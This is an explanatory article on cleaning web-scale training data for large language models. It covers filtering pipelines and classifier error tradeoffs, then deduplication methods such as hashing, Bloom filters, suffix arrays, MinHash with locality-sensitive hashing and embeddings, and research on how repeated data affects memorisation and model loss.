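# Data cleaning for large language model training

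## What a training corpus is and the order in which it is cleaned

A training corpus is the collection of text, and often images, that a large language model learns from. Most of it comes from the public web, and when raw it is full of repeated pages, menus, advertising, personal details and material that is illegal or that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. Data cleaning means finding this material and deciding whether to delete, alter or keep it. Software does most of the cleaning, because a raw collection can contain hundreds of billions of pages.

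### Pretraining, tokens and the sources of text

Developers build a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most data and teaches the model to predict how each passage in the corpus continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Beam, which the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors.

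Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples and feedback on the model's answers to teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage where a model forms its core knowledge, so cleaning matters most for pretraining data.

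Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Very little of a crawl is prose. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 79.51 tebibytes of compressed raw pages and 5.96 tebibytes of text extracted from them, about a thirteenth as much. Only 626 million of that crawl's 2.1 billion pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. A developer who pools a hundred monthly crawls therefore collects many pages repeatedly, which explains many of the duplicates.

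Large companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists a crawler called ClaudeBot alongside Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub, licensed datasets, some users' conversations, and "acquired physical texts". It reports a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, some from datasets of captioned images. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also lists audio and video for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

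The mix of data varies a lot between models. In the corpus for the small Chinese and English model described in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), books, encyclopedias, academic papers and scientific material make up roughly a tenth, and code makes up 6%. In Beam's training mixture, code makes up 35%, the same share as general English web pages, and science and mathematics make up another 24%.

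### Why developers clean it

Repetition wastes computing power, because a second copy of a page takes as much to process as the first. Reflection started from 245 billion web pages and discarded 148 billion as exact copies. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise a passage and reproduce it, which is a problem if the passage is somebody's home address or a chapter of a copyrighted novel.

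Other reasons for cleaning concern what the text contains. Some of it is illegal to hold, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some contains dangerous knowledge, such as help with building weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists removing such knowledge among the uses of data curation, along with reducing copyright and privacy violations. Some text is merely unpleasant, such as abuse and pornography, but a model trained to predict it can also produce it. Post-training can suppress such output, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data strongly affects what a system can do and tends to do.

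Developers must remove illegal material. Filtering out other unwanted text involves a tradeoff, because any filter that catches it will also remove some text that nobody objected to.

### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

A classifier is a model that gives each document, or each token, a score for how likely it is to belong to some category. The developer picks a threshold, and whatever scores above it goes. Precision is the share of the flagged documents that really are unwanted. Recall is the share of all the unwanted documents that the filter catches. Take an invented collection of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are unwanted:

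| Threshold | Unwanted, flagged | Legitimate, flagged | Unwanted, missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 80/150 = 53% | 80/100 = 80% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 5 | 45 | 55/60 = 92% | 55/100 = 55% |

Raising the threshold keeps 65 more legitimate documents and 25 more unwanted ones. No setting of this classifier avoids both errors, so the choice depends on which does more harm.

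Real figures can look much better. Reflection converted PDF files into text with a model that reads page images, and that model sometimes got stuck repeating itself. A detector for these faulty pages reached 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and it wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages. But precision depends on how common the unwanted material is. Reflection's figures imply that about one page in 180 was faulty. If faulty pages had been ten times rarer, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would have dropped to about 46%, and more than half of the pages the detector deleted would have been clean. Precision falls in the same way for filters that target rare kinds of harmful text.

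### One pipeline from start to finish

Companies usually describe their data cleaning in a sentence or two. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions "deduplication and classification", and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication, quality filtering, and the filtering of pornography, violent content, and child sexual abuse material. Reflection published much more about the data cleaning for Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download and modify its parameters), including how much text several of the steps removed.

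The pipeline first extracts the text from each web page, using a parser built to preserve formulas and program code. It then removes exact copies by hashing, which gives each text a short fingerprint. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so the software can find copies without comparing pages side by side. This step cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

Classifiers then sort the remaining documents into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English, and other languages, so that filters can be tailored to each group. Within each group, the software looks for near-duplicates, such as a mirrored page with a different footer. A MinHash prefilter, which estimates overlap from compact numerical signatures, finds pairs that are probably alike. An edit-distance check then confirms or rejects each pair by counting the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed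 to turn one document into the other. The software drops whichever document ranks lower on source and quality. Reflection accepts some wrong deletions at this step in exchange for speed, and sometimes skips the edit-distance check for very long documents or highly repetitive clusters.

Quality filtering removes text that would teach the model little. It starts with simple rules on properties such as document length and average word length, then applies trained classifiers to every group except mathematics. The volumes below are in trillions of tokens and leave out the non-English pages, which went through a similar process separately.

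| Stage | All four groups | General English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies removed, pages sorted | 111.0 | 100.8 | 0.86 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 52.7 | 47.0 | 0.55 |
| Rule-based filters applied | 19.5 | 14.9 | 0.30 |
| Quality classifiers applied | 9.7 | 6.7 | 0.30 |

Less than a tenth of the text that entered the near-duplicate stage survived to the end. Deduplication and quality filtering removed nearly all of the rest, while filtering for harmful content removed little.

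Reflection has two safety steps. One filters out sexual content so that the model does not learn to produce it, and the other removes sensitive personal data so that the model cannot repeat it. Reflection does not report where these steps come in the sequence or how much they removed. It lists tailored detection of individual harms as future work, which suggests that Beam's corpus had no dedicated filter for harms such as weapons knowledge.

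### Keeping test questions out

Another cleaning step removes benchmark questions from the corpus. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to evaluate their models, and copies of those questions appear on web pages and in code repositories. A model that saw a question in pretraining may answer it correctly from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability.

Reflection breaks each test item into every overlapping run of 13 tokens and removes any training document that contains at least 30% of the item's distinct runs. A 62-token question, for example, has 50 such runs, so 15 matches are enough. A single copied stretch of 27 tokens contains 15 runs, so a document that quotes a little under half of the question is removed.

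The share is measured against the test item alone, so the length of the training document doesn't affect it. This matters for long pages. If a page of 10,000 tokens contains the entire question, Reflection's measure gives 100%, whereas a measure of overlap that divided by all the runs in both texts would give about half a percent and miss the match.

This method can miss paraphrases and translations, which may share no run of 13 tokens with the original. Reflection acknowledges the same weakness in a related check that it uses in post-training, which compares runs of seven characters, and calls it "a practical but imperfect control". For programming-contest problems, it also compared numerical representations of meaning and had a language model help judge whether a training solution would solve a test problem with only mechanical changes. That kind of review suits a curated set of problems,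 but would take a great deal of compute over tens of billions of web pages.

### Which steps run without people

97 billion documents are too many for people to read, so software in the Beam pipeline goes through them. People decide what the software should look for and judge whether it is finding it.

| Step | Runs without people? | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing exact copies and near-duplicates | Yes | Set the similarity threshold and rank the sources |
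| Rule-based quality filters | Yes, once chosen | Look at what a proposed rule would delete before adopting it |
| Quality classifiers | Yes, once trained | Write the grading instructions and pick hard test cases |
| Filtering sexual content, scrubbing personal data | Yes | Define what counts as unwanted |
| Removing test questions | Yes | Choose the tests to protect and the cut-off |
| Setting the goals of the cleaning | No | Decide which errors are tolerable |

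For the English pages, Reflection wrote a prompt by hand telling a strong language model how to recognise a good document. That model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and a small classifier trained on the labels scored the rest. A mistaken instruction in the prompt would therefore have affected the whole corpus.

To catch such mistakes, Reflection assembled a small set of tricky documents by hand, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open-source quality classifier, scored 0.52 at ranking the good documents above the bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. Reflection chose the test, so the gap may overstate its classifier's advantage, but a score of 0.52 is still a good reason to check an existing classifier before using it.

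### Why the order matters

Steps that need little computation usually come first because they leave fewer documents for the slower ones. Computing a fingerprint takes one quick pass over a document, whereas the textbook method for edit distance fills in a table of a million cells to compare two documents of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the collection's size: 245 billion pages would make about 3 × 10²² pairs, and 97 billion would make about a sixth as many. MinHash avoids most of those comparisons, but it still needs a signature for every document. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents another openly described model, gives this as the reason for removing exact copies before near-duplicates. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) applies the same logic to a Hindi corpus, starting with a blocklist of web addresses and ending with a language model that grades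 educational quality and toxicity.

Developers disagree about whether to filter or deduplicate first. *Olmo 3* (2025) applied simple rules to 252.6 billion documents before any deduplication, and ended with 9.7 billion. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, also removes near-duplicates last, after filtering for quality and masking personal data. This order is convenient for a corpus that grows month by month, because each new batch must be compared with everything already accepted.

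Whether deduplication or quality filtering runs first can change which pages remain. Suppose two near-identical pages differ just enough that one passes the quality rules and the other fails. If deduplication runs first and keeps the one that fails, filtering then removes it and both are lost. Filtering first avoids this, but it means running the filters on many pages that deduplication would have removed anyway. Reflection deduplicates first but considers quality when choosing which copy to keep, which should make this loss rarer.

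Placing a crude filter early also prevents later, more careful steps from evaluating the text it deletes. Many pipelines start with a standard set of rules about what ordinary prose looks like. Reflection tried those rules on the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam. They would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all, because formulas and program listings don't look like ordinary prose. Beam's pipeline therefore sorts pages by subject before applying any quality rules.

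## How duplicate text is found

Exact copies are the easiest duplicates to find, and they made up more than half of the raw pages in the Beam pipeline. Copies that differ by a date, a menu or a paragraph need other methods. Suffix arrays find passages that recur in otherwise different documents, MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording, and embeddings find documents that are similar in meaning but worded differently. Developers often run two or three of these methods in turn, because each misses duplicates that another catches.

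### Hashing whole documents

To find exact copies, software computes a fingerprint of each document with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. It compares each document's hash with those of earlier documents and drops the document if it finds a match. Storing a 64-bit hash takes 8 bytes per document. Two different texts can produce the same hash by accident, but with 64-bit hashes the chance of this happening at all in a corpus of a billion documents is only about 3%.

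Exact matching misses copies that differ by even one character. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news story that begins "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one copy and "(AP)" in another but is otherwise identical. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible cause of such differences. Programs that extract text from PDF files and web pages make different small mistakes, so the same article can yield several slightly different texts.

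Developers can relax the test by hashing something other than the full text. The CCNet pipeline, which processes Common Crawl pages, converts everything to lower case, splits it at line breaks and hashes each piece. For RealNews, a collection of news articles, developers hashed only the first 100 characters of each article. This catches copies that differ only after that point, but it misses copies with a different opening and treats different articles that open alike as duplicates. When Lee and colleagues searched RealNews with a more sensitive method, they found 13.6% of its articles were still near-duplicates.

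### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter does the same job as a list of hashes in less memory. It consists of a long row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions that each map a document to one position in the row. To record a document, the software sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check another document, the software looks at the bits at that document's positions. If any bit is 0, the document is certainly new, so the filter never misses an exact copy. If all the bits are 1, the document has probably appeared before, but other documents may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes flags a new text as a copy.

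*Improve MinhashLSH for Deduplication on Large Scale Dataset* (Huang, 2025) gives the standard formula for the size of a Bloom filter. For n documents and a false-positive rate ε, the filter needs m = −n ln ε / (ln 2)² bits and k = (m/n) ln 2 hash functions. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, that comes to 24 bits per document and 17 hash functions. A billion documents then need 3 gigabytes instead of 8.

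This saving comes with three limitations. The developer must estimate the number of documents in advance, because the error rate rises if the filter holds more than planned. Documents cannot be removed, since clearing one document's bits might erase part of another's record. A match also does not show which earlier document caused it.

Some pipelines fill the filter with short word sequences instead of whole documents, and drop a document when enough of its sequences have already appeared anywhere in the corpus. Khan and colleagues tested this on 50,000 scientific articles, including copies they had made by cutting articles short or extracting the text with a different tool. The method caught most of the copies, but when copies were rare, many of the articles it flagged were originals. It was also slow, with their version of the procedure used to build DataComp-LM, an open training corpus,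 taking almost three hours to process the articles.

### Suffix arrays for repeated passages

Many pages are original except for a paragraph that also appears on thousands of other pages. A suffix array finds such passages without anyone having to decide in advance where they begin or end.

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The word "banana" has six suffixes: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and their starting positions, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, form the suffix array. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same string next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours because both begin with "ana", which occurs twice in the word.

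To find repeated passages in a corpus, the software joins all the documents into one sequence, sorts its suffixes, and counts how many opening tokens each suffix shares with the next one in the list. Lee and colleagues treated matches of 50 tokens or more as repeated passages and deleted the extra copies. They had found that matches shorter than 10 tokens were common in ordinary writing. They found no false positives in a sample of 25-token matches they read, and doubled that length to be safe.

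"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" used a suffix array to find repeated passages in C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web text. Building the array took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory, and the array filled 1.5 terabytes. About 7% of C4's tokens were in repeated passages. One 61-word filler sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times.

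A suffix array misses templates in which something changes every few words, such as airline advertisements that swap in new cities and months. Lee and colleagues warn that credits and attributions often recur across documents, so deleting duplicates may remove the attribution and leave the borrowed text.

### Why working in shards distorts the result

A 1.5-terabyte array for C4 is manageable, but modern corpora are many times larger. Developers usually split them into shards and build a separate array for each, so the software never compares copies in different shards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*.

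In a simple model, C copies of a passage fall at random into N shards, and the software deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. A copy survives only if the other C − 1 copies all land in other shards, which happens with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With 100 shards, 99% of copies survive when a passage occurs twice, and 83% when it occurs 20 times. When it occurs 1,000 times, the expected number of survivors is 0.04, so the passage usually disappears altogether. The number of shards depends on computing capacity, and reducing it from 100 to 20 lowers the survival rate for 20 copies from 83% to 38%.

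Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent avoid this by counting across the whole corpus. Their software splits documents at paragraph, line and sentence breaks and joins any piece shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows. It replaces numbers with a placeholder, except in code, and then hashes each piece. Identical pieces get the same hash on every machine, so adding up the machines' counts gives the true total. The method misses repeated passages that start or stop in the middle of a piece, and it treats sentences that differ only in their numbers as copies.

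A formula then sets how many copies of each piece to keep:

T = ⌈1 + (g − 1) × α⌉, where g = C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1) and α = max(0, 1 − L/512)

C is the number of copies, L is the length in characters, and the outer brackets mean rounding up. N is now a setting that controls how strict the rule is, not the number of shards, and Wang and colleagues used 33.3. The formula keeps seven of ten copies of a 100-character piece, but only one of ten copies of a 600-character piece. To avoid leaving holes in documents, the software deletes surplus text only in stretches of at least 100 characters, so more copies may remain than the formula gives.

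Global counting was tested on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Removing near-duplicate documents cut the collection from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and global counting then reduced it to 905 billion. A model trained on the result averaged 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.8 using suffix arrays in shards and 52.1 when exactly one copy of every piece was kept. The 0.1 difference between global counting and sharded suffix arrays is too small to show that global counting produces a better model. The stronger argument for global counting is that it lets the developer choose how much repetition to keep.

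### MinHash and the overlap between documents

Most developers look for near-duplicate documents with MinHash. Khan and colleagues list GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose training data went through it. It treats a document as a set of short overlapping word sequences and estimates how much two sets have in common. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that both documents contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

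J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and closes at five" and "The museum opens at ten on weekdays and closes at five" each contain nine three-word sequences.

| Where they occur | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | the museum opens; museum opens at; on weekdays and; weekdays and closes; and closes at; closes at five |
| First only | opens at nine; at nine on; nine on weekdays |
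| Second only | opens at ten; at ten on; ten on weekdays |

Six of the twelve distinct sequences occur in both, so the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5.

Comparing full sets is slow for long documents, so MinHash replaces each set with a few numbers. A hash function gives each of the twelve sequences an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the lowest number for each sentence. Each sequence is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. If that sequence is one of the six that both sentences share, the two minimums agree; otherwise they differ, because the sentence without it has a higher minimum. The chance of agreement is therefore 6/12, which is the Jaccard similarity, and the same reasoning holds for any two sets.

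With a single hash function, the minimums of two documents either match or don't, so the software repeats the procedure with many functions and stores each document's minimums as its signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the documents' similarity. With 128 functions, the typical error is about 0.04 for two documents with a similarity of 0.5.

MinHash compares sets, so moving a paragraph from the top of a page to the bottom barely changes the result. It misses rewording and excerpts. If one copy of an article breaks off halfway, its similarity to the full article is only about 0.5. Khan and colleagues built a test set with many such truncated copies, and the best threshold for it was 0.5, while many pipelines use 0.7 or 0.8.

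### Bands, rows and the chance of detection

Even with short signatures, comparing every pair of documents would take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids nearly all of those comparisons. The software splits each signature into b bands of r rows, with one value per row, and sorts documents into buckets by the contents of each band. Two documents become a candidate pair only if they match in every row of at least one band.

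The chance of that depends on their similarity s:

1. The two signatures agree in any one row with probability s.
2. They agree in all r rows of a band with probability s^r.
3. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
4. They differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
5. They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 8 bands of 8 rows, if a pair has a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.168. All eight bands fail to match with probability 0.832⁸, or 0.23, so the software finds 77% of these pairs. It finds about 3% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5 and 99% of those at 0.9.

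Other arrangements move the curve:

| Bands × rows | Values per signature | Found at s = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| 16 × 4 | 64 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 × 16 | 64 | under 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 56% |
| 16 × 8 | 128 | 6% | 61% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 450 × 20 | 9,000 | under 0.1% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Adding rows to each band makes the band harder to match and shifts the curve towards higher similarities, while adding bands gives a pair more chances to match and shifts the curve towards lower ones. The curve is steepest near s = (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.77 for 8 bands of 8 rows and 0.50 for 16 bands of 4. Rearranging the same 64 values can reduce missed duplicates only by adding false candidates, or the reverse. Making the curve sharper requires longer signatures. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 rows,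 which separates pairs at 0.5 from pairs at 0.8 almost perfectly but needs 70 times as many values as 16 bands of 8 rows.

False candidates matter less if a slower check follows. Lee and colleagues computed the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. If it exceeded 0.8, they also computed the edit similarity, which is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer document, and required that to exceed 0.8 too. They then linked matching documents into clusters. The usual last step is to keep one document from each cluster. Some faster systems skip the check and treat every candidate as a duplicate, so the curve in the table alone determines how likely they are to treat a pair as duplicates.

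### Making MinHash faster

MinHash has two main costs: computing the signatures, and storing and searching the bands. Recent systems attack one or the other.

*SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) finds duplicates using graphics processors (GPUs). Its hash function computes each sequence's value from the previous sequence's value with a few arithmetic operations, and the GPUs then compare all the signatures in a bucket with one another. On 100 gigabytes of news articles, SEDD took 135 seconds with four GPUs. A widely used Python program took almost six hours on 64 processor cores, 158 times as long, but it uses an unusually slow hash function. A more informative comparison is with NeMo Curator, an existing GPU tool, which took 1,049 seconds on the same hardware, 7.8 times as long as SEDD. With 32 GPUs, SEDD processed 1.2 trillion tokens in about three hours.

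SEDD's speed comes with little loss of accuracy. On a sample of a million articles, comparing every possible pair of signatures flagged 289,229 documents as duplicates. SEDD found 281,355 of them and flagged 1,909 others.

A conventional index stores every document's band values, and Khan and colleagues found that lookups and insertions took more than 85% of the running time. Their method, LSHBloom, replaces the index with one Bloom filter per band and drops a document if any filter finds a match. On 39 million academic papers, it took 3 hours instead of 37 and used 11 gigabytes of disk instead of more than 200. Because a false match in any filter is enough to drop a document, b filters that each have a false-positive rate p have a combined rate of 1 − (1 − p)^b. Khan and colleagues set the combined rate at one in ten billion for this run, which makes the extra errors negligible.

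Huang, then an intern at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, built a similar system and measured smaller savings of 87% in memory and 38% in time on an 80-gigabyte corpus. In a second test, on 1,500 artificial documents, ordinary MinHash caught 54% of the planted duplicates and the Bloom filter version caught 53%. The Bloom filter speeds up the index but does not help find duplicates that MinHash misses.

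### Corpora that keep growing

Bloom filters are a poor fit for a growing corpus because the developer has to fix their capacity in advance. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026), a paper from Zyphra, describes an alternative that the company has used on more than 30 billion documents.

PUFFER reduces each band to a 64-bit number and stores these numbers on disk in sorted lists, with one list per band for each batch of documents. It searches the lists for a new document's numbers and drops the document if it finds any of them. It occasionally merges lists to limit how many it has to search. With 16 bands, the index takes 128 bytes per document.

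In tests, PUFFER indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours and was 11 times as fast as LSHBloom. These times exclude computing signatures, which took nearly three hours per 25 million documents with the standard Python library, so the speedup for a whole pipeline is smaller. A full run, from raw files to cleaned ones, processed 2.5 billion documents in about five hours on eight machines.

In that run, Yang and colleagues fed PUFFER the documents in 100 batches of about 25 million each. It removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last ones. Duplication within each batch hardly changed, so almost all of the increase came from documents that matched something in an earlier batch. Cleaning each batch separately would have left those documents in.

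Because each list is labeled with the name of its dataset, PUFFER can also remove a dataset from the index, for example after a licensing complaint. In a ten-billion-entry index, this took between 2 milliseconds and 6 minutes, depending on how far merging had gone. Removing a dataset does not restore documents that PUFFER rejected because they resembled the removed ones. To recover those, the developer has to process the later batches again.

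### Embeddings for documents that say the same thing

Two reports of the same event may share almost no five-word sequences, so all the methods described so far would count them as different. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

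*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of embedding-based deduplication that most later work follows. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the software computes an embedding for every document and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. It then measures cosine similarity between the documents in each cluster, treats those above a threshold as duplicates, and keeps one document from each group of duplicates. Clustering makes the comparison feasible, but similar documents in different clusters are never compared. Computing the embeddings takes more computation than comparing them, because a neural network has to process the entire corpus.

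*SemDeDup* reports that the method removed half the data from a subset of LAION, a collection of captioned images, with little loss of performance.

In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a small model built at Meta from a pool of more than 15 trillion tokens. The pool came from 194 sources, several of them derived from Common Crawl. They removed exact copies by hash, then documents whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.92. Together the two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly overlap between the Common Crawl collections. Hashing alone is good at finding that kind of overlap, and Zhao and colleagues give no separate figure for the embeddings, so it is hard to tell how much the embeddings contributed.

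Choosing the threshold is harder than for MinHash, because a cosine of 0.92 does not translate directly into an amount of shared words. Pages on the same narrow technical subject can score very high and still contain different information. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents in which up to 99.96% were duplicates, but reports that a fixed cut-off such as 0.95 removes too much near the boundary. It instead uses a weighted vote for pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00, which keeps some of the technical documents that a fixed cut-off would delete.

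### Boilerplate, chains and short texts

Menus, legal notices and page templates can cause software to match pages with different content and to miss real copies. Suppose two pages each carry the same 900 words of menus and legal text and 100 words of their own. They share about 900 of 1,100 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.82, so the software will probably treat them as duplicates. Suppose instead that two sites publish the same 500-word article and each adds 250 words of its own menus. Their similarity is about 0.5, so software with a threshold of 0.8 misses the copy. Carefully extracting the main text first prevents much of this error.

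Extracting the main text doesn't help when the article itself follows a template. Lee and colleagues matched parking advertisements in C4 that differ only in the name of the restaurant, and losing one of those does no harm. In other templated pages, the few words that differ carry the information. Lee and colleagues also matched two Wikipedia pages on different categories of a television award, which share a layout but list different winners. Son and colleagues show two stock-market articles about different companies that open with the same paragraph about profit margins.

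Clustering can group dissimilar documents through a chain of similar ones. Suppose a document contains 1,000 distinct sequences and each new version replaces 100 of the original ones. Neighbouring versions have a similarity of 0.82, so the software links each to the next. After five revisions, the first and last versions share 500 of 1,500 sequences, a similarity of 0.33, yet they are in the same cluster and the software keeps only one document from it. Most of the clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933.

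PUFFER avoids giant clusters by treating each band separately and never joining the matches. Chains of matches can still cause deletions, though. The index keeps the band numbers of documents rejected for resembling earlier batches, because those numbers are needed if someone later withdraws a dataset. A new document can therefore match a rejected one and be removed, even if it is quite different from everything in the corpus.

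All the overlap methods work poorly on short texts because there is little to compare. The two museum sentences differ by one word, but their similarity is 0.5 with three-word sequences and only 0.17 with five-word ones. Two 1,000-word documents that differ by one word would still have a similarity of 0.99 with five-word sequences. A suffix array search with a 50-token minimum can't match a shorter text even to an identical copy. Lee and colleagues had this problem with a collection of single news sentences, 90% of which were under 50 tokens.

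Many developers discard short documents. Son and colleagues drop anything under 200 characters before they look for duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues drop anything under 50 words. Developers who keep short texts can still remove exact copies, because hashing a whole document works at any length.

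## How many copies to keep

After software groups the copies of a text, the developer has to decide how many to keep in the training data. The first careful experiments, in 2021 and 2022, supported keeping only one, but later results are more mixed. Repeating a few documents hundreds of times can damage a model, but several passes over well-chosen text do much less harm, and documents with many copies are sometimes better than average.

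### Copies and memorisation

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on C4 as published, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted every token that belonged to a 50-token stretch copied exactly from the training data.

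| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass of training, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. Prompting increased copying. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 closely reproduced what came next more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data were about as good as the original model, and sometimes better, at predicting text that had no copy in the training data. Lee and colleagues observed no disadvantages, but they say they did not investigate the negative effects of deduplication.

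Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of times a string occurs in the training data affects how often a model reproduces it. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for 100-character strings from the training data. The models reproduced a string that occurred ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The models very rarely reproduced strings that occurred only once, so a home address on a single page is much safer than one that fifty sites have copied. An attacker also has to tell copied output from invented output, which duplication makes easier. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the best detection method recognised up to 60% of heavily duplicated strings but only 10% of those that occurred once.

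Deduplication is least effective at preventing memorisation of the most widely copied texts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a further test of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact repeats cut the share that the model had memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, it made no difference. This is probably because every detection method misses some copies, so a text with hundreds of copies can lose most of them and still appear many times.

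### A few documents repeated many times

Duplication can also make a model worse at predicting text it has never seen. In 2022 Danny Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small fraction of the training data many times and left the rest unique. This raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on unseen text, and the loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. They described the damage as equivalent to making the model smaller.

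Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, criticise the design of that experiment. Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which was too few for the large models and far more than the small ones needed. They also expressed the loss in performance in parameters, which is hard for developers to use because they budget in computing power.

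Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, and with several multiples of that amount. Their largest model had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. Nine tenths of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The researchers varied the remaining tenth, using, for example, 69 million tokens repeated ten times or 690,000 tokens repeated 1,000 times.

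The worst results again lay between the extremes. For the largest model, the most harmful pool was about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. That pool was less than 0.1% of the distinct text in the training data. For the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, the most harmful pool was about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times.

Across all sizes, the worst setting raised loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%. This sounds minor, but loss falls slowly as computing power grows. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted this curve to runs without repetition, where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

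L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Extra computing power cannot lower the first term. If repetition makes the second term 13.5% larger, total loss for the 344-million-parameter model rises by less than 3%. A run without repetition would have reached the same loss with (1/1.135)^(1/0.317) = 0.67 times the computing power, so repetition has wasted a third of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues report this one-third waste for the worst setting of their largest model, and 19% for their smallest.

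They explain the damage with a much simpler model, a linear regression that includes only some of the relevant variables. The missing variables act as noise, which tends to cancel out across independent examples but is identical in every copy of the same example. As a result, r copies of an example contribute r² to the variance of the estimate, while r independent examples would contribute r. If there is only one number to estimate and a tenth of the data consists of examples that each appear r times, the variance is about 0.9 + 0.1r times that of a clean sample of equal size, so it doubles when r is about 11.

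When the regression has many parameters to estimate, the damage can shrink again as the pool of repeated examples becomes very small, because a few examples can distort only a small part of the result. Simulations of the regression show the same peak in damage as the language models, but this does not prove that the cause is the same.

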